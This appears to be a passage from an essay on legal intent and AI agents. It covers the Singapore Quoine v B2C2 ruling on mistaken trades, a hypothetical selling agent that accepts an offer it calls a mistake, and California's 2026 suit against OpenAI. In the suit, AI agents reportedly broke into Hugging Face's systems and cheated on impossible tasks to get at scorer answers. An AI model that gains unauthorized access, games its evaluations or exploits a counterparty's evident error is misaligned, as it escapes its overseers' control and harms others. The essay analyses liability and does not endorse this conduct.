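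Four of the five judges considered the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It would do "just what it was programmed to do", so its actions depended on Boonen's choices. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the software's offer. If so, it also asked whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of the mistake. The majority found that Boonen lacked the required knowledge, as Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

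The court treated the software much as Berkich treats the toy car with its notched disk. The software passes the form check, because quoting the fallback price made sense if the aim was to keep trading when orders were scarce. But nothing in it represented the possibility that a buyer was mistaken, so there was no point in asking what the software knew. Another programmer could have written the same code hoping to profit from somebody's broken system. The trades would have been identical but the court might have reached a different result, so a record of the software's behaviour couldn't have settled the case.

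The trial judge and the appeal court disagreed about when the programmer's knowledge matters. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes the trial judge's view that courts should consider the programmer's state of mind at the time of writing the relevant part of the program. The appeal court extended the period to when the contract was made. If Boonen had learned the day before the trades that Quoine's system was broken, and had left his software running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted only under the appeal court's rule.

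### Less predictable agents

Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, so *Quoine* doesn't settle how to treat an agent built on a language model. The Court of Appeal described a deterministic program as one that gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses to new conditions. Both descriptions fit B2C2's software, but a language model may fit only the first. If a developer removes the randomness from the choice of each token, the model may always give the same answer to the same prompt, even though nobody chose that answer or could have predicted it.

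The court's reason for looking to the programmer depends on the second description. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that algorithms are bound by parameters the programmer sets. Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoins, but the developer of a language model doesn't choose the prices an agent will later quote.

Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a £300 conference ticket for as much as possible. A buyer's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers £3,000. The seller's agent writes that this must be a mistake, and accepts. Neither the user nor the model's developer knew about the offer, so if a court considered only what they knew, the sale would probably stand, despite what the agent wrote.

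The court might instead treat the agent's information as the user's knowledge, as courts often do with what an employee learns at work. It would then need something like the premise and basing checks. The sentence about a mistake is some evidence that the agent noticed the error. To test whether the agent took advantage of it, the buyer could replay the sale with a message confirming that the £3,000 offer was deliberate. If the agent accepted in the same way, the mistake probably made no difference to its decision, and it may just have been following its instruction to get the highest price.

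### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's wider approach to safety. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight, and that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). It also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, Scripps News, 2026).

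These allegations concern what OpenAI knew, did and told the public. California could prove them without establishing whether the agents wanted to understand the scorer or steal the answers, or had intentions at all. Bonta said at a press conference that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". Alabama's investigation has the same focus. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) describes an AI model that "gained unauthorized access" to computer networks, but its subpoena concerns OpenAI's oversight and safeguards.

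Evidence about the agents could still matter in California's case, because the state says that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta called it one of 80 known incidents. If agents had often responded to impossible tasks by cheating, OpenAI could have predicted that they would cheat again without knowing their motive, just as a farmer can expect a bull that has broken through several fences to break through another.

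A law that punished only intentional break-ins would be harder to apply. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor couldn't rely on a programmer's state of mind the way the Singapore court did. Only the agents could then have had the intention, and METR's records don't show clearly enough what they intended.
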